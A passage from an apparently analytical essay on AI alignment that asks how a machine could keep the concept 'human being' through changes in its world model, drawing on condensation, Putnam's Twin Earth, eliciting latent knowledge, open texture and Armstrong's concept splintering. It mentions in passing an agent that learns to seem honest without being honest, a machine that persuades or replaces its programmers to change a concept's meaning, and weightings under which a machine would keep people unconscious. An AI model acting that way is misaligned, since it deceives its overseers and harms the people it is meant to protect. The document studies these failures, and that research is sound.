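Another participant, who also criticised the commenter's view, argued that the difficulty starts when no human is there to check. While people are present, the machine can predict what they will actually say. Once they are absent, the question "would a human accept this?" has to refer to a stand-in inside the machine, which need not resemble a person.

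A third participant thought that training would prevent this. Suppose the machine learns by predicting the next word in a philosopher's books. Even if it simulates the fields in the philosopher's brain, it also has to extract the philosopher's opinions from the simulation. Training would require this constantly, so the machine should become very good at it.

The critic replied that the machine could make the same correct predictions in other ways. It might have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or the state of the computer memory that stored the books. After the philosopher leaves or someone overwrites the memory, the machine's rule still gives an answer, but the answer is no longer about philosophy.

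Engineers normally guard against such mistakes by testing a system on data kept out of its training. The critic replied that test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so the same accidental connections hold in both. The defender suggested that a person could always remain present, and that a company would have a strong financial reason to fix a machine whose predictions got worse after training.

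The defender seems right about the examples. A machine that learns from thousands of writers in thousands of rooms can't succeed by tracking one patch of air. Programmers could also test it on people it has never encountered. But no test can cover a question that no human being will ever answer, and a machine that acts on its own will face many such questions. Suppose it has to decide overnight whether a new kind of emulation is a human being. The programmers can ask people about similar cases, but they can't check the machine's prediction for this one unless they delay the decision.

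Another commenter argued that a machine that didn't understand our concepts wouldn't understand our science books either, and would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which could take decades. If it can learn about electrons from our books, it can probably learn about our values from them too. This is a good reason to expect that a machine trained on human writing can predict how we use the words "human being".

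However, a machine that can predict how we use a concept may still have a goal that doesn't refer to that concept. A man may know that his neighbour would be delighted to receive $10,000, but the neighbour has no way to make him want to hand it over. Similarly, the machine might predict exactly what we would call a human being and still protect something else.

### Condensation

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has developed a related theory called condensation. It starts from a list of questions that a model has to answer. In the review *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as few pages as possible, no matter how many are stored.

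Suppose the desk answers medical questions about three patients. The answers draw on 100 pages of human anatomy and five pages about each patient. We can compare three ways to arrange the notebooks:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one patient | Pages fetched for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 115 | 115 |
| A complete notebook for each patient | 105 | 315 |
| One notebook on anatomy and one for each patient | 105 | 115 |

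The last arrangement is at least as good as the others in both columns. Ordinary compression only minimises the total length, so a single notebook would be enough, even if a clerk had to decode all of it before answering anything. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, describes the advantage of condensation as local relevance: a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

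In this example, the anatomy notebook contains what the patients have in common as human beings. Eisenstat proved that if two sets of latent variables both come close to the minimum for every combination of questions, the two sets approximately correspond. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) roughly summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data.

*A Summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation also covers concepts at several levels. In one example, 36 points on a plane form four clusters in two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. This example is closer to everyday concepts than a single coin is, since "human being" comes under "mammal"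 and covers billions of individuals.

In a perfect condensation, any single observation must be enough to determine every variable that contributes to it, a strict condition much like redundancy. In the information desk example, one patient's answers would have to reveal all the anatomy that the patients share. Demski notes that some data lack even an approximately perfect condensation. The theory also does not account for the computing resources required, and its results depend on the rather artificial assumption that visitors ask several questions at once.

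*Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) acknowledges that the best examples are still artificial, and describes cases where concepts don't match one to one. Suppose someone repeatedly moves one step left or right at random, and two people summarise a long record of this walk, each noting the walker's position at a different set of moments. Each of one person's variables then nearly follows from a few of the other's, but matches no single one. If "human being" behaved like this, a machine's counterpart would be several variables that we would have to combine, and changing one would alter only part of the concept.

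Condensation also depends on the questions a machine has to answer. A machine that answers medical questions about people benefits from a notebook on human anatomy, while one that only predicts the total energy in a room might never need it. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't fully reflect Eisenstat's view, since it can also pick out a correct set of variables, though only for a given set of questions.

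### Recovering concepts from varied data

Other researchers assume that hidden concepts produced the data, and ask when a learner can recover them. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) proves, without assuming a particular kind of concept, that a learner can do this if the classes in the data are diverse enough. For instance, a few white cats and black dogs among the training pictures would have kept the cat-and-dog program from sorting by colour.

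*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, which learn by predicting the next word or part of a word. Its theorem assumes that the possible next words are diverse enough and that the text so far almost completely determines the hidden concepts. Under these assumptions, the model's internal representation is approximately a weighted sum of the concepts' log probabilities, plus a constant. If "human being" were one of these concepts, researchers might be able to find it with fairly simple methods. But the second assumption can fail in disputed cases, because the text may not determine whether its subject is a human being.

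### More than one natural category

Even if the natural abstraction view is right, it may not determine what "human being" means, because several natural categories could fit the word equally well. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on how to divide their observations into parts, but different divisions can produce different natural latents.

For example, we could divide a man's body into parts and sample cells from each. Cells from his arm and cells from his leg both reveal his genome, and once we know it, we can learn much less about one sample from the other. The genome is therefore roughly a natural latent over his cells, and any competent biologist would discover it. But the cells in a flask of HeLa also have a genome that is roughly a natural latent over them. We could instead divide the man's life into days. What he says on Monday and what he says on Friday both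 reveal his character and many of his memories. A latent of this kind describes his mind, and an emulation might share it without having any living cells.

Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post doubted that our concepts are simply there for a machine to find. We can describe a thermostat as wanting its sensor to be at 20 °C, or as wanting the whole room to be at 20 °C, and its ordinary behaviour fits both descriptions. The participant thought that a very intelligent machine would likewise have to choose how to interpret us. Someone else replied that there are facts about which imaginary situations would satisfy a person, but no such facts about a thermostat.

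The reply is convincing for most uses of "human being". Almost everyone would say that a heated mannequin isn't one, even if they had never considered the case before. But many people have no settled opinion about emulations, and those who have one disagree with each other. A machine with an accurate model of people would predict this disagreement, but someone would still have to tell it whether to protect living bodies, minds or both.

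## Fixing the meaning by pointing at examples

Hardly anyone learns the words "human being" from a definition. Parents point at people and talk about them, and within a few years their child applies the words correctly to strangers, newborns and people in wheelchairs. Some philosophers think such words also get their meaning from examples. On this view, "human being" refers to whatever kind of thing the examples belong to, and it may take centuries to find out what that kind is.

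### Water before chemistry

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this view in the 1970s. They opposed the theory that a word refers to whatever fits the description a speaker has in mind. Under that theory, if a man thinks of water as the clear, drinkable liquid that fills rivers, his word "water" refers to any liquid that fits that description.

In 1975, Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a very complicated formula, which he shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have described what they called "water" in the same way. Putnam thought that the man on Earth was nevertheless talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ. If a traveller had brought the man a glass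 of XYZ and he had called it water, he would have been wrong, though nobody could have shown it at the time.

What the two men refer to therefore depends partly on the samples around them. Putnam proposed that water is anything that is the same liquid as our samples, and that chemists find out what being the same liquid consists in. (A human body is mostly water, so the double could not really be an exact copy. Putnam also told the story with two metals, aluminium and molybdenum, which largely avoids this difficulty.)

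Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and a chain of speakers connects later uses of the name to that baby. A later speaker can use the name to refer to that person even if everything the speaker believes about them is false.

Putnam's view fits the history of "human being" fairly well. Aristotle thought that people perceive and feel with their hearts and that the brain cools the blood. He was wrong about how people work, but he was talking about the same creatures as a modern doctor. Many people have believed that a human being is a creature with an immortal soul. If there are no souls, the description theory implies that their term "human being" referred to nothing, while Putnam's view implies that they were talking about people and were mistaken about souls. An ontology shift looks much less dangerous on this view, because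 the samples remain after the theory changes.

### One sample, many kinds

A teacher who points at a woman is also pointing at an organism, a primate, an adult and a person. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the gesture doesn't determine whether she is meant as an example of an organism, a primate or a person.

More samples narrow the meaning. Pointing at a newborn baby rules out "adult". If the teacher can also point at things that are not human beings, a chimpanzee rules out "primate" and a flask of HeLa cells rules out "anything with human DNA". But everything with a human mind that the teacher can point at also has a living human body, so no sample shows whether something with a human mind but no such body would be a human being. A patient who will never regain consciousness might show whether a living human body is enough without a working mind,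 but only if the teacher already knows whether to call that patient a human being. People who disagree about what a human being is will disagree about this too.

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed the problem in the 1980s and concluded that a speaker must also have some description in mind, such as "animal". The description narrows down which kind the samples are meant to represent, but it brings back part of the definition that pointing was supposed to replace.

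Putnam's account has a similar gap. Two samples are the same liquid if they share the important properties, and he accepted that which properties are important depends on people's interests. This matters more for a human being than for water, whose chemical composition explains nearly everything people want from it. A surgeon is mainly interested in a patient's anatomy, and an old friend in the patient's memories and character.

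Samples can also turn out to belong to more than one kind. In 1863, the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, now known as nephrite and jadeite. People went on calling both jade. Discovering what the samples were made of did not determine how people would use the word afterwards.

### Teaching a machine by examples

Paul Christiano applied much the same idea to machines in his comment under Arbital's article, where he blamed the diamond puzzle on definitions that programmers write by hand. Pärnpuu attributes the article to Yudkowsky, though other people could edit it. Christiano considers a machine that has learned what a programmer is from what it sees and hears. If it later adopts a new physics, it can use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is according to the new theory. More likely it won't have to, because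 its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics. Its beliefs about programmers may even help it choose between physical theories, since a theory in which programmers can't exist is hard to reconcile with years of talking to them.

Six months later, Christiano still thought his objection was serious, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have arrived at it independently. He said that the researchers he had spoken to at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, gave a subtler justification when pressed, but that he knew of no publication that explained it. He did agree that making a machine care about things in the world is a real problem.

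Christiano is probably right about the machine's beliefs, but that doesn't settle how it will act. Two machines could have the same internal numbers even if engineers trained one among people and the other among mannequins so lifelike that the cameras recorded the same images. On Putnam's view, "human being" might refer to people for one machine and to mannequins for the other. But both would rescue the same things from the same burning building, because what a machine does depends on its present state and what it senses. A history of pointing at people may therefore give a machine's word the right referent without making the machine protect people. To protect them, it would also have to treat its own judgments as evidence that could be wrong, as the man in 1750 would have done if a chemist had been able to show him that his glass contained XYZ.

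Yudkowsky's article describes a proposal in which programmers would show the machine labelled pictures, and its goal would refer to whatever caused the pictures labelled "diamond", not to the pictures themselves. Feeding the webcam fake pictures would then achieve nothing, because diamonds would not have caused them.

To use this goal, the machine needs a model in which it can look up causes. Yudkowsky suggests restricting its hypotheses to causal models, such as dynamic Bayesian networks, which state how each variable influences others from one moment to the next. The hope is that the best such model would already contain a category for diamonds, perhaps as one of many thousands. This could still fail if the best network simulated some other program and the diamonds were represented only within that program.

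Even in a readable model, a picture has many causes. A photograph of a woman exists because she stood there, light bounced off her, the camera worked and a programmer wanted a photograph of a human being. Pictures of mannequins can rule out the camera as the meaning of "human being", since it produced those too, but they can't rule out the programmer's belief that a human being was there, which was present whenever the programmer used the label. Christiano also found that a very advanced machine might suspect that distant superintelligences were simulating machines just like it, and those superintelligences could then influence what it considered the most probable cause of its data.

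When several causes fit, Yudkowsky thinks the machine should ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the candidates. De Blanc's corridor agent would pursue such a mixture when it valued the middle square at 0.496. But the machine may have trouble finding its programmers, for example if its instructions describe them as things made of carbon atoms. Identifying them as the people who appear on a particular webcam avoids this problem, but then anyone who takes over that webcam counts as a programmer, and the machine can't switch to a new camera.

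Christiano would say that the machine can relearn "programmer" the same way as before. Yudkowsky suggests that programmers may be easier to find than most things, because they are the agents who caused the machine's code. This identifies programmers by a description, much as Devitt and Sterelny would expect.

A machine that asks questions can also influence the answers. If "human being" means whatever the programmers will call a human being, the machine can change the meaning by persuading or replacing them. Yudkowsky therefore wants the machine to treat the boundaries of its categories as a historical fact that its own actions can't alter.

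### Things that people care about but never see

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, imagines a machine that tries to learn what a man wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he rarely hears about. He would much prefer the world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so he ranks the two worlds about equally. If the pictures happen to include a news report about mass graves, he ranks that world low, and the machine may conclude that he wants genocides to stay out of the news.

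More data might not correct this. Suppose the man rates 1,000 worlds, 100 of them contain a genocide, and the pictures reveal it in only five. The rule "he gives a low rating to worlds with a genocide" is wrong about 95 of his ratings, while the rule "he gives a low rating to worlds with pictures of mass graves" is right about all of them. A machine that picks the best-fitting rule will choose the one about pictures, which is the wrong one, and more ratings of the same kind will only increase its confidence in that rule.

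The same thing can happen with labels for "human being". If the people who label the pictures mistake a few distant mannequins for people, "whatever looks human to the labellers" fits their labels better than "human being" does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) write in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that Yudkowsky discussed this problem under the heading "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". He was mostly concerned with errors in the data, but they expect the problem to be hard even without errors.

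*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent could instead learn to give answers that people would judge to be true, which looks the same as honesty as long as people judge correctly. The theorem doesn't show that dishonesty is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that also examine what happens inside the agent.

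Wentworth traces the genocide example to a more general difficulty. The man in the example wants people to actually be happy, including people he will never meet or think about, and not just to believe that they are. What he values therefore can't be his own estimate of the world. It can't be the complete physical state of the world either, because people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. Wentworth's answer is that people value latent variables in their own models of the world, meaning things such as trees, cars and other people, whose existence they infer from what they see and hear.

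In his simplified version, the man chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in his model. His choices depend only on his estimates of X, so they can't show which estimates are mistaken. They also don't reveal how much he values variables he can't affect, such as the happiness of a stranger on another continent.

Asking the man to rank the machine's planned actions instead of pictures would help only if he could foresee their effects. He can't work out all of those effects, and his model of the world may predict some of them wrongly. Other plans may not fit into his model at all, just as genetic engineering would have made little sense to someone in the Middle Ages.

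Some latent variables correspond to nothing real. If the man wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, a machine with an accurate model can't find anything to make happy. If the machine adopts his model instead, it can represent his wish but may predict the world badly. Pärnpuu gives a simpler example, in which someone asks a machine to find a sister who doesn't exist.

People sometimes respond to such discoveries by finding a new reason to pursue an old goal. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who helps the poor because of her faith and then stops believing in God. She may keep helping them because she thinks it is decent. A machine given only her original reason would have no basis for continuing.

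Unlike "ghost," "human being" has billions of examples, and anyone who studies some of them learns about the rest. A machine is therefore more likely to find several things the words could refer to than to conclude that they refer to nothing.

### Concepts from human writing

Babies can learn a word from a few examples because they have already narrowed down its possible meanings. Today's language models may have a similar advantage, because developers first train them to predict vast amounts of human writing.

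Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith points out that a model has to understand human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early in its development. By contrast, early humans had no concept of genes, so natural selection could not make them want to spread their genes and produced hunger and lust instead.

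Carlsmith distinguishes between having a concept and being motivated by it. For example, someone may know what would delight his neighbour but not want to provide it. Carlsmith claims only that human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motives if they are already present when those motives form. This seems plausible, but it doesn't specify how much more likely. He also mentions that researchers often find recognisable human concepts inside current models, but he acknowledges a selection effect, because researchers are more likely to notice concepts they can recognise.

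He still thinks the motives of future systems may well be quite alien. His main reason for hope is that a machine doesn't need exactly our concepts if its job is to follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions. Image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make mistakes on specially designed pictures that would not fool a person. Similarly, a machine whose concept of "human being" differs slightly from ours might be safe in the situations it actually meets.

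Defining a term by pointing at examples depends on keeping the resulting definition away from strong search. Carlsmith accepts that a machine that optimised extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a world with almost nothing we value. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in machines smarter than we are, even if they only had to follow instructions.

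### Can a few clear cases settle the whole concept?

Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine a machine that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. They want it to report whether the diamond is still there, even when someone has tampered with the camera. The aim covers only clear cases, such as when a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake. They set aside cases where it is less clear whether anyone has stolen anything, such as when someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years.

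Which cases are clear depends on the concept, since nobody thinks that the gradual replacement of a man's atoms amounts to stealing him.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that even a modest method of this kind could have surprisingly far-reaching consequences. The paper considers a method that learns from questions and answers about easy cases. The method is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set.

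Programmers could then use the method repeatedly, perhaps beginning with photographs of people standing in good light. If the method correctly identifies a woman lying under a sheet, they add her to the labelled cases and run it again. They can safely combine the old and new rules, because if neither ever wrongly classifies something as human, the combination doesn't either. If the method keeps finding new cases until none remain, the combined rule classifies every case correctly.

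The article argues that this is implausible. People sometimes change their concepts when they meet a very unfamiliar case, and how they change them depends on what they want. In the article's example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced foreign pilot then arrived without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have classified him in more than one way, and they chose according to their purposes. If the labelled cases contain only plain facts, it is unclear how a machine could learn from them which choice people would make.

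The article argues that even a machine designed to stop when a case becomes too strange would need knowledge of what people value to recognise such a case. A commenter imagines robotic surgery that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. Doing the same to a diamond would not bother anyone. A machine given only the information that the change preserved every shape would have no basis for treating the dog differently from the diamond.

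Other commenters think the argument assumes too much. One objects that it starts with questions that have clear answers and later includes cases where the question's meaning has become unclear. If we assume the method works there too, it is no surprise that it seems to encode our values. The article doesn't prove that such a method is impossible or show that the repeated process would reach every case. The process could add new cases forever and still miss most cases, just as steps of 1, ½, ¼ and so on along a line never go beyond 2.

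Another commenter suggests that the machine could answer "ambiguous". If we don't want anyone to burn in a volcano, a machine can keep everyone away from volcanoes without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. One participant points out that people learn each other's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone else has understood. But people already have human bodies and share most human interests, and they can ask each other to explain.

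Clear examples can probably teach a machine to recognise human beings in a wide range of ordinary situations, and "ambiguous" is a sensible answer in many of the others. That answer is less useful when the machine has to choose. If a hospital's computers are already running an emulation and there is only enough power for either the emulation or a patient's ventilator, the machine has to decide which to keep on.

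## Treating the extension to new cases as a choice

Two doctors could agree about every human being who has lived so far and still disagree about whether the hospital's emulation is one. On a view the philosopher Friedrich Waismann put forward in 1945, neither doctor is necessarily misusing the term, because the way people have used "human being" until now may not settle such a case. If it doesn't, someone has to decide how to extend the term, and that decision depends on what people care about.

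### Open texture

A word has what Waismann called open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any other fact settles whether the word applies (Shapiro and Roberts 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*). In Waismann's example, a man goes next door to check that a cat is there. He sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. The people who taught the man the word "cat" never considered such an animal, so nothing they said or did settles whether the word applies to it.

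Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we can make it precise by agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. No definition removes open texture, because nobody can list in advance every way a doubt might arise. A word can be precise in everyday use and still have open texture. "Mother" used to cause little trouble, because the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the baby, until doctors learned to transfer embryos from one woman to another.

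Shapiro and Roberts say speakers can respond to a new case by deciding whether the word applies, letting the word take on several senses, or coining new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". A programmer could coin new terms in place of "human being" and give a machine separate instructions for living human bodies and for copies of human minds. This would avoid a dispute over the word, but she would still have to choose the instructions, and her new terms would also have open texture.

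Putnam's followers can reply that some words refer to natural kinds, whose boundaries scientists discover. Waismann's second example was gold, which philosophers usually treat as a natural kind. He imagined a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new sort of radiation. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, which would presumably settle that case. Shapiro and Roberts point out, without rejecting natural kinds, that the right classification depends on its purpose. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. A natural kind fixes the meaning of a word only if speakers want the word to refer to that kind. Most speakers want this for "gold". People who disagree about emulations may disagree about whether they want it for "human being".

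Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Perhaps the word "cat" definitely applies to the strange animal, and the man just can't be certain that it does. The difference matters for a machine, which should investigate further only if there is an answer to find. At least part of the dispute about emulations seems to be about meaning, since two people could know exactly how an emulation works, and even whether it is conscious, and still disagree about whether it is a human being.

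*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) describes open texture as an essential part of Waismann's opposition to reductionism. If "human being" leaves some cases open, a physical definition that classifies every arrangement of particles as human or not can't have the same meaning. Whoever wrote the definition decided the open cases, perhaps without noticing.

### Grue

In 1955, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little past cases alone settle about new ones. Something is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

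We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Suppose a woman grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours. To explain "green" to her, we would have to say that it means grue for things examined before the date and bleen for all others, so "green" would seem contrived to her. Goodman answered that we should prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions.

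We could invent a similar word for people, which applies to human beings whom someone meets before 2100 and to robots that nobody meets before then. Every photograph a teacher could label today fits this word as well as it fits "human being", yet nobody would extend the concept that way. People share strong preferences about how to extend a concept to new cases, and these usually settle the matter. Emulations are harder to classify than emeralds because our preferences about emulations conflict.

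### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Learning what something consists of can create new cases of this kind. Yudkowsky compares two on Arbital. One is whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon for a diamond-making machine. The other is whether a chimpanzee counts as a person.

Physical facts don't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. This decay matters to someone who wants a monument that will last a million years, but not to someone who wants diamonds for cutting glass. Yudkowsky says we can't guess how the machine would decide without knowing more about the machine.

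Chimpanzees share many of our brain areas, and he supposes that they can plan and feel empathy. But their frontal cortex is smaller, and they lack recursive language, the ability to build sentences inside other sentences. Even if we knew all the biology, we could still ask whether to care about chimpanzees as we care about people. A programmer who redefines "person" as "anything that can plan and feel empathy" chooses to include them. Adding recursive language to the definition excludes them, along with a woman who has lost her language after a stroke.

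If there are moral truths, someone who decides that chimpanzees don't matter could be mistaken, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could be morally mistaken about carbon-14. Extending a concept can therefore be a choice even if some choices are wrong. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong notes that people who believe in moral truths and people who don't can agree that nobody today can write out a complete morality for a machine to follow.

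Yudkowsky suggests that separating the routine part of the translation from the disputed part may help. A method might first learn to find carbon in a world where every carbon atom has six neutrons. Spotting atoms that may or may not count as carbon, and asking people about them, would be a further task.

### Armstrong's account of splintering

In 2020, Armstrong proposed a mathematical description of the disputed part. He represents a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as pressure or having a living body. E is the set of environments, or situations the model covers. Q gives the probability that a situation of one type is also of another, such as the probability that something that speaks has a living body.

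Armstrong wanted a description that would apply to both gas laws and everyday beliefs, without assuming that anyone has a perfect model. AIXI could move from classical to quantum physics without its calculations marking the change as unusual. Armstrong compares the two imperfect models directly.

A model M* is a *refinement* of M if it covers at least the same situations and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q takes each situation in the new model to its counterpart in the old one, usually by leaving out details that the old model doesn't include. For example, the ideal gas law gives the same pressure, about 24.9 bar, for one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation includes differences between gases, such as how much room their molecules take up, and gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The map q leaves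 out which gas is in the container, so it takes both situations to the same situation in the old model.

A reward function R gives each situation in the old model a score. To carry the goal over to the new model, Armstrong requires that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)).

Armstrong's equation gives a new situation e* the score of its old counterpart, much as de Blanc's method does. But it applies only where a counterpart exists. The better model usually covers other situations too, and the equation doesn't constrain their scores, so many versions of R* can satisfy it. A refinement *splinters* the goal if several natural versions of R* agree on the old cases but disagree on new ones.

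Many refinements cause no splintering. The goal of keeping a container below 20 bar carries over to the new gas equation, because pressure means the same in both models. Armstrong's example of a feature that does splinter is total rest mass in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, heating the box makes the whole slightly heavier while the rest masses of its molecules stay the same. "Keep the total mass constant" could then refer to the mass of the whole box or to the sum of its molecules' rest masses.

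Everyday concepts splinter too. Armstrong observes that people in honour cultures probably thought of honour as one thing, although it combined reputation, chastity, keeping one's word and a readiness for revenge. He expects happiness to splinter in the same way. Today, happy people tend to have friends, good health, carbon-based bodies and continuous experience. We can already say that the carbon is unimportant and that statues of happy people don't count. But he thinks the question of whether someone without continuous experience could be happy has no answer yet, and that people will have to choose one.

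### Four features of a human being

We can see how "human being" might split into several concepts by imagining a machine that describes everything by four features: a human genome, a living body, speech and human parents. Its training cases are talking adults, who have all four features, and chairs, which have none. The machine gives each feature a weight and counts a thing as a human being if the weights of the features it has add up to more than 0.5.

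Any weights that sum to 1 fit the training cases perfectly, because every adult scores 1 and every chair scores 0. Here are three such weightings:

| Case | Features present | 0.25 for each feature | 0.7 for genome, 0.1 for each other | 0.7 for speech, 0.1 for each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking adult | all four | 1: yes | 1: yes | 1: yes |
| Chair | none | 0: no | 0: no | 0: no |
| Cell culture | genome | 0.25: no | 0.7: yes | 0.1: no |
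| Unconscious patient | genome, body, parents | 0.75: yes | 0.9: yes | 0.3: no |
| Emulation | speech | 0.25: no | 0.1: no | 0.7: yes |
| Talking humanoid robot | speech | 0.25: no | 0.1: no | 0.7: yes |

Equal weights give verdicts most people would probably accept, apart from the disputed one on the emulation. But they work less well if the machine tries to maximise the total score, because four flasks of cells score as much as one person and cost much less to keep.

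Weights can also be negative. Suppose the genome gets a weight of 1, the body and the parents get 0.5 each, and speech gets −1. These weights sum to 1 as well, but the unconscious patient now scores 2, twice as much as a talking adult, so the machine would have a reason to keep people unconscious. Armstrong gives a similar example with coloured cubes, and he points out that a reversed weight does no harm while the features still occur together. If the machine only hears a voice on the telephone, it can infer from Q that the speaker has the other three features and reach the correct score of 1.

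Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, and the adults and chairs cover only two, so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible ways to classify the other 14. More training cases reduce that number. A newborn has the same three features as the unconscious patient, so one correctly labelled newborn rules out the weighting that favours speech. A flask labelled "no" rules out the weighting that favours the genome.

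These labels don't settle whether the emulation is a human being, because more than one rule fits them. If we choose to add up weights and compare the total with 0.5, the newborn's three features must have a total weight of more than 0.5. Speech must then have less than 0.5, so the emulation doesn't count. Another rule would accept anything that either speaks or has both a living body and human parents. It agrees with every label so far and includes the emulation.

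No rule that uses only these four features can separate the emulation from the robot, since both have speech and none of the other three. If a programmer labels a talking robot "no", she also excludes the emulation, even if she didn't mean to. To treat them differently, the machine needs a fifth feature, such as whether the thing is a detailed copy of a particular person's brain. Armstrong considers the missing feature the real difficulty. Ordinary probability theory can handle the right feature once a model contains it, but someone or something must first introduce it.

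### What a machine could do when its goal splinters

Armstrong's first remedy is for the machine to compare several versions of its goal that fit the training cases, and to treat a conflict between them over a new case as a warning that the case is unfamiliar.

The comparison has to start from the training cases each time the machine learns to recognise a new feature. Suppose it can at first detect only speech. When it moves into the wider world, it continues to count things that speak as human beings. Later it learns to recognise living bodies, but by then its goal clearly refers to speech, so it detects no conflict. If it had gone back to the training cases and checked both features, it would have found that "things that speak" and "things with living bodies" fitted them equally well.

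When versions conflict, a very cautious machine could judge each plan by its lowest score under any version, but its decision would still depend on which versions someone thought to include. Suppose the hospital can power either the ventilator or the emulation, but not both. The patient's lowest score in the table is 0.3 and the emulation's is 0.1, so the machine keeps the ventilator on. If we add a fourth version that gives speech a weight of 1 and everything else 0, which also fits the adults and chairs, the patient's lowest score falls to 0 while the emulation's stays at 0.1. The machine then switches off the ventilator.

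The machine could also ask people. To save their time, Armstrong suggests asking only where the versions conflict. Developers can apply a similar idea during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a method that trains an agent on situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be situations where an unintended goal and the true goal lead to different actions. But the method needs a correct score for each situation, and people disagree about what that score should be for an emulation.

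Another remedy is to preserve features that were always present in training. A machine that has learned to tell happy people from sad ones might replace them all with smiling robots, because nothing in its training indicated that being human mattered. Armstrong proposes a penalty, based on log Q(e), that grows as a situation becomes less likely in the training environment, so a world full of robots would get a very large penalty.

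Armstrong admits that this is almost certainly too restrictive. The machine would penalise people who lacked a feature that everyone in its training data happened to share, and even the passing of time could count as a departure from training. Designers would have to exempt certain features. He suggests, for instance, that a medical system trained on healthy people could treat digestion and brain activity separately and focus on the brain. That may be sensible, but it requires designers to decide what matters in a patient.

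### From concept extrapolation to value generalisation

Armstrong later called the solution to splintering *concept extrapolation*. The episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, explains it as extending a machine's concepts sensibly to different situations. For example, a machine might have to extend its concept of mass after learning special relativity, or its concept of "hot dog" when a picture shows an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread.

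By 2026 Armstrong was seeking money and colleagues for a research programme on *value generalisation*, the extension of human values and preferences to new situations. The first part of *Value generalisation theory of change* presents most failures of AI alignment as failures to generalise values. This claim is very broad, and in 2020 he had warned against ideas that seem to explain everything.

The second part of *Value generalisation theory of change* explains why Armstrong thinks values are harder to extend than scientific concepts. Scientists can drop a concept that has stopped being useful. A machine whose goal is to avoid human suffering can't drop "suffering", so it has to redefine the concept. A machine with unlimited observations and computing power could in principle answer every empirical question, but he argues that observations alone don't determine the moral choices.

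He divides the task into three steps. The machine has to recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters, select the relevant concepts, and weigh them to reach a verdict. He thinks language models are already good at the third step, because they can compare philosophical views, but that this is little use if they start with the wrong concepts.

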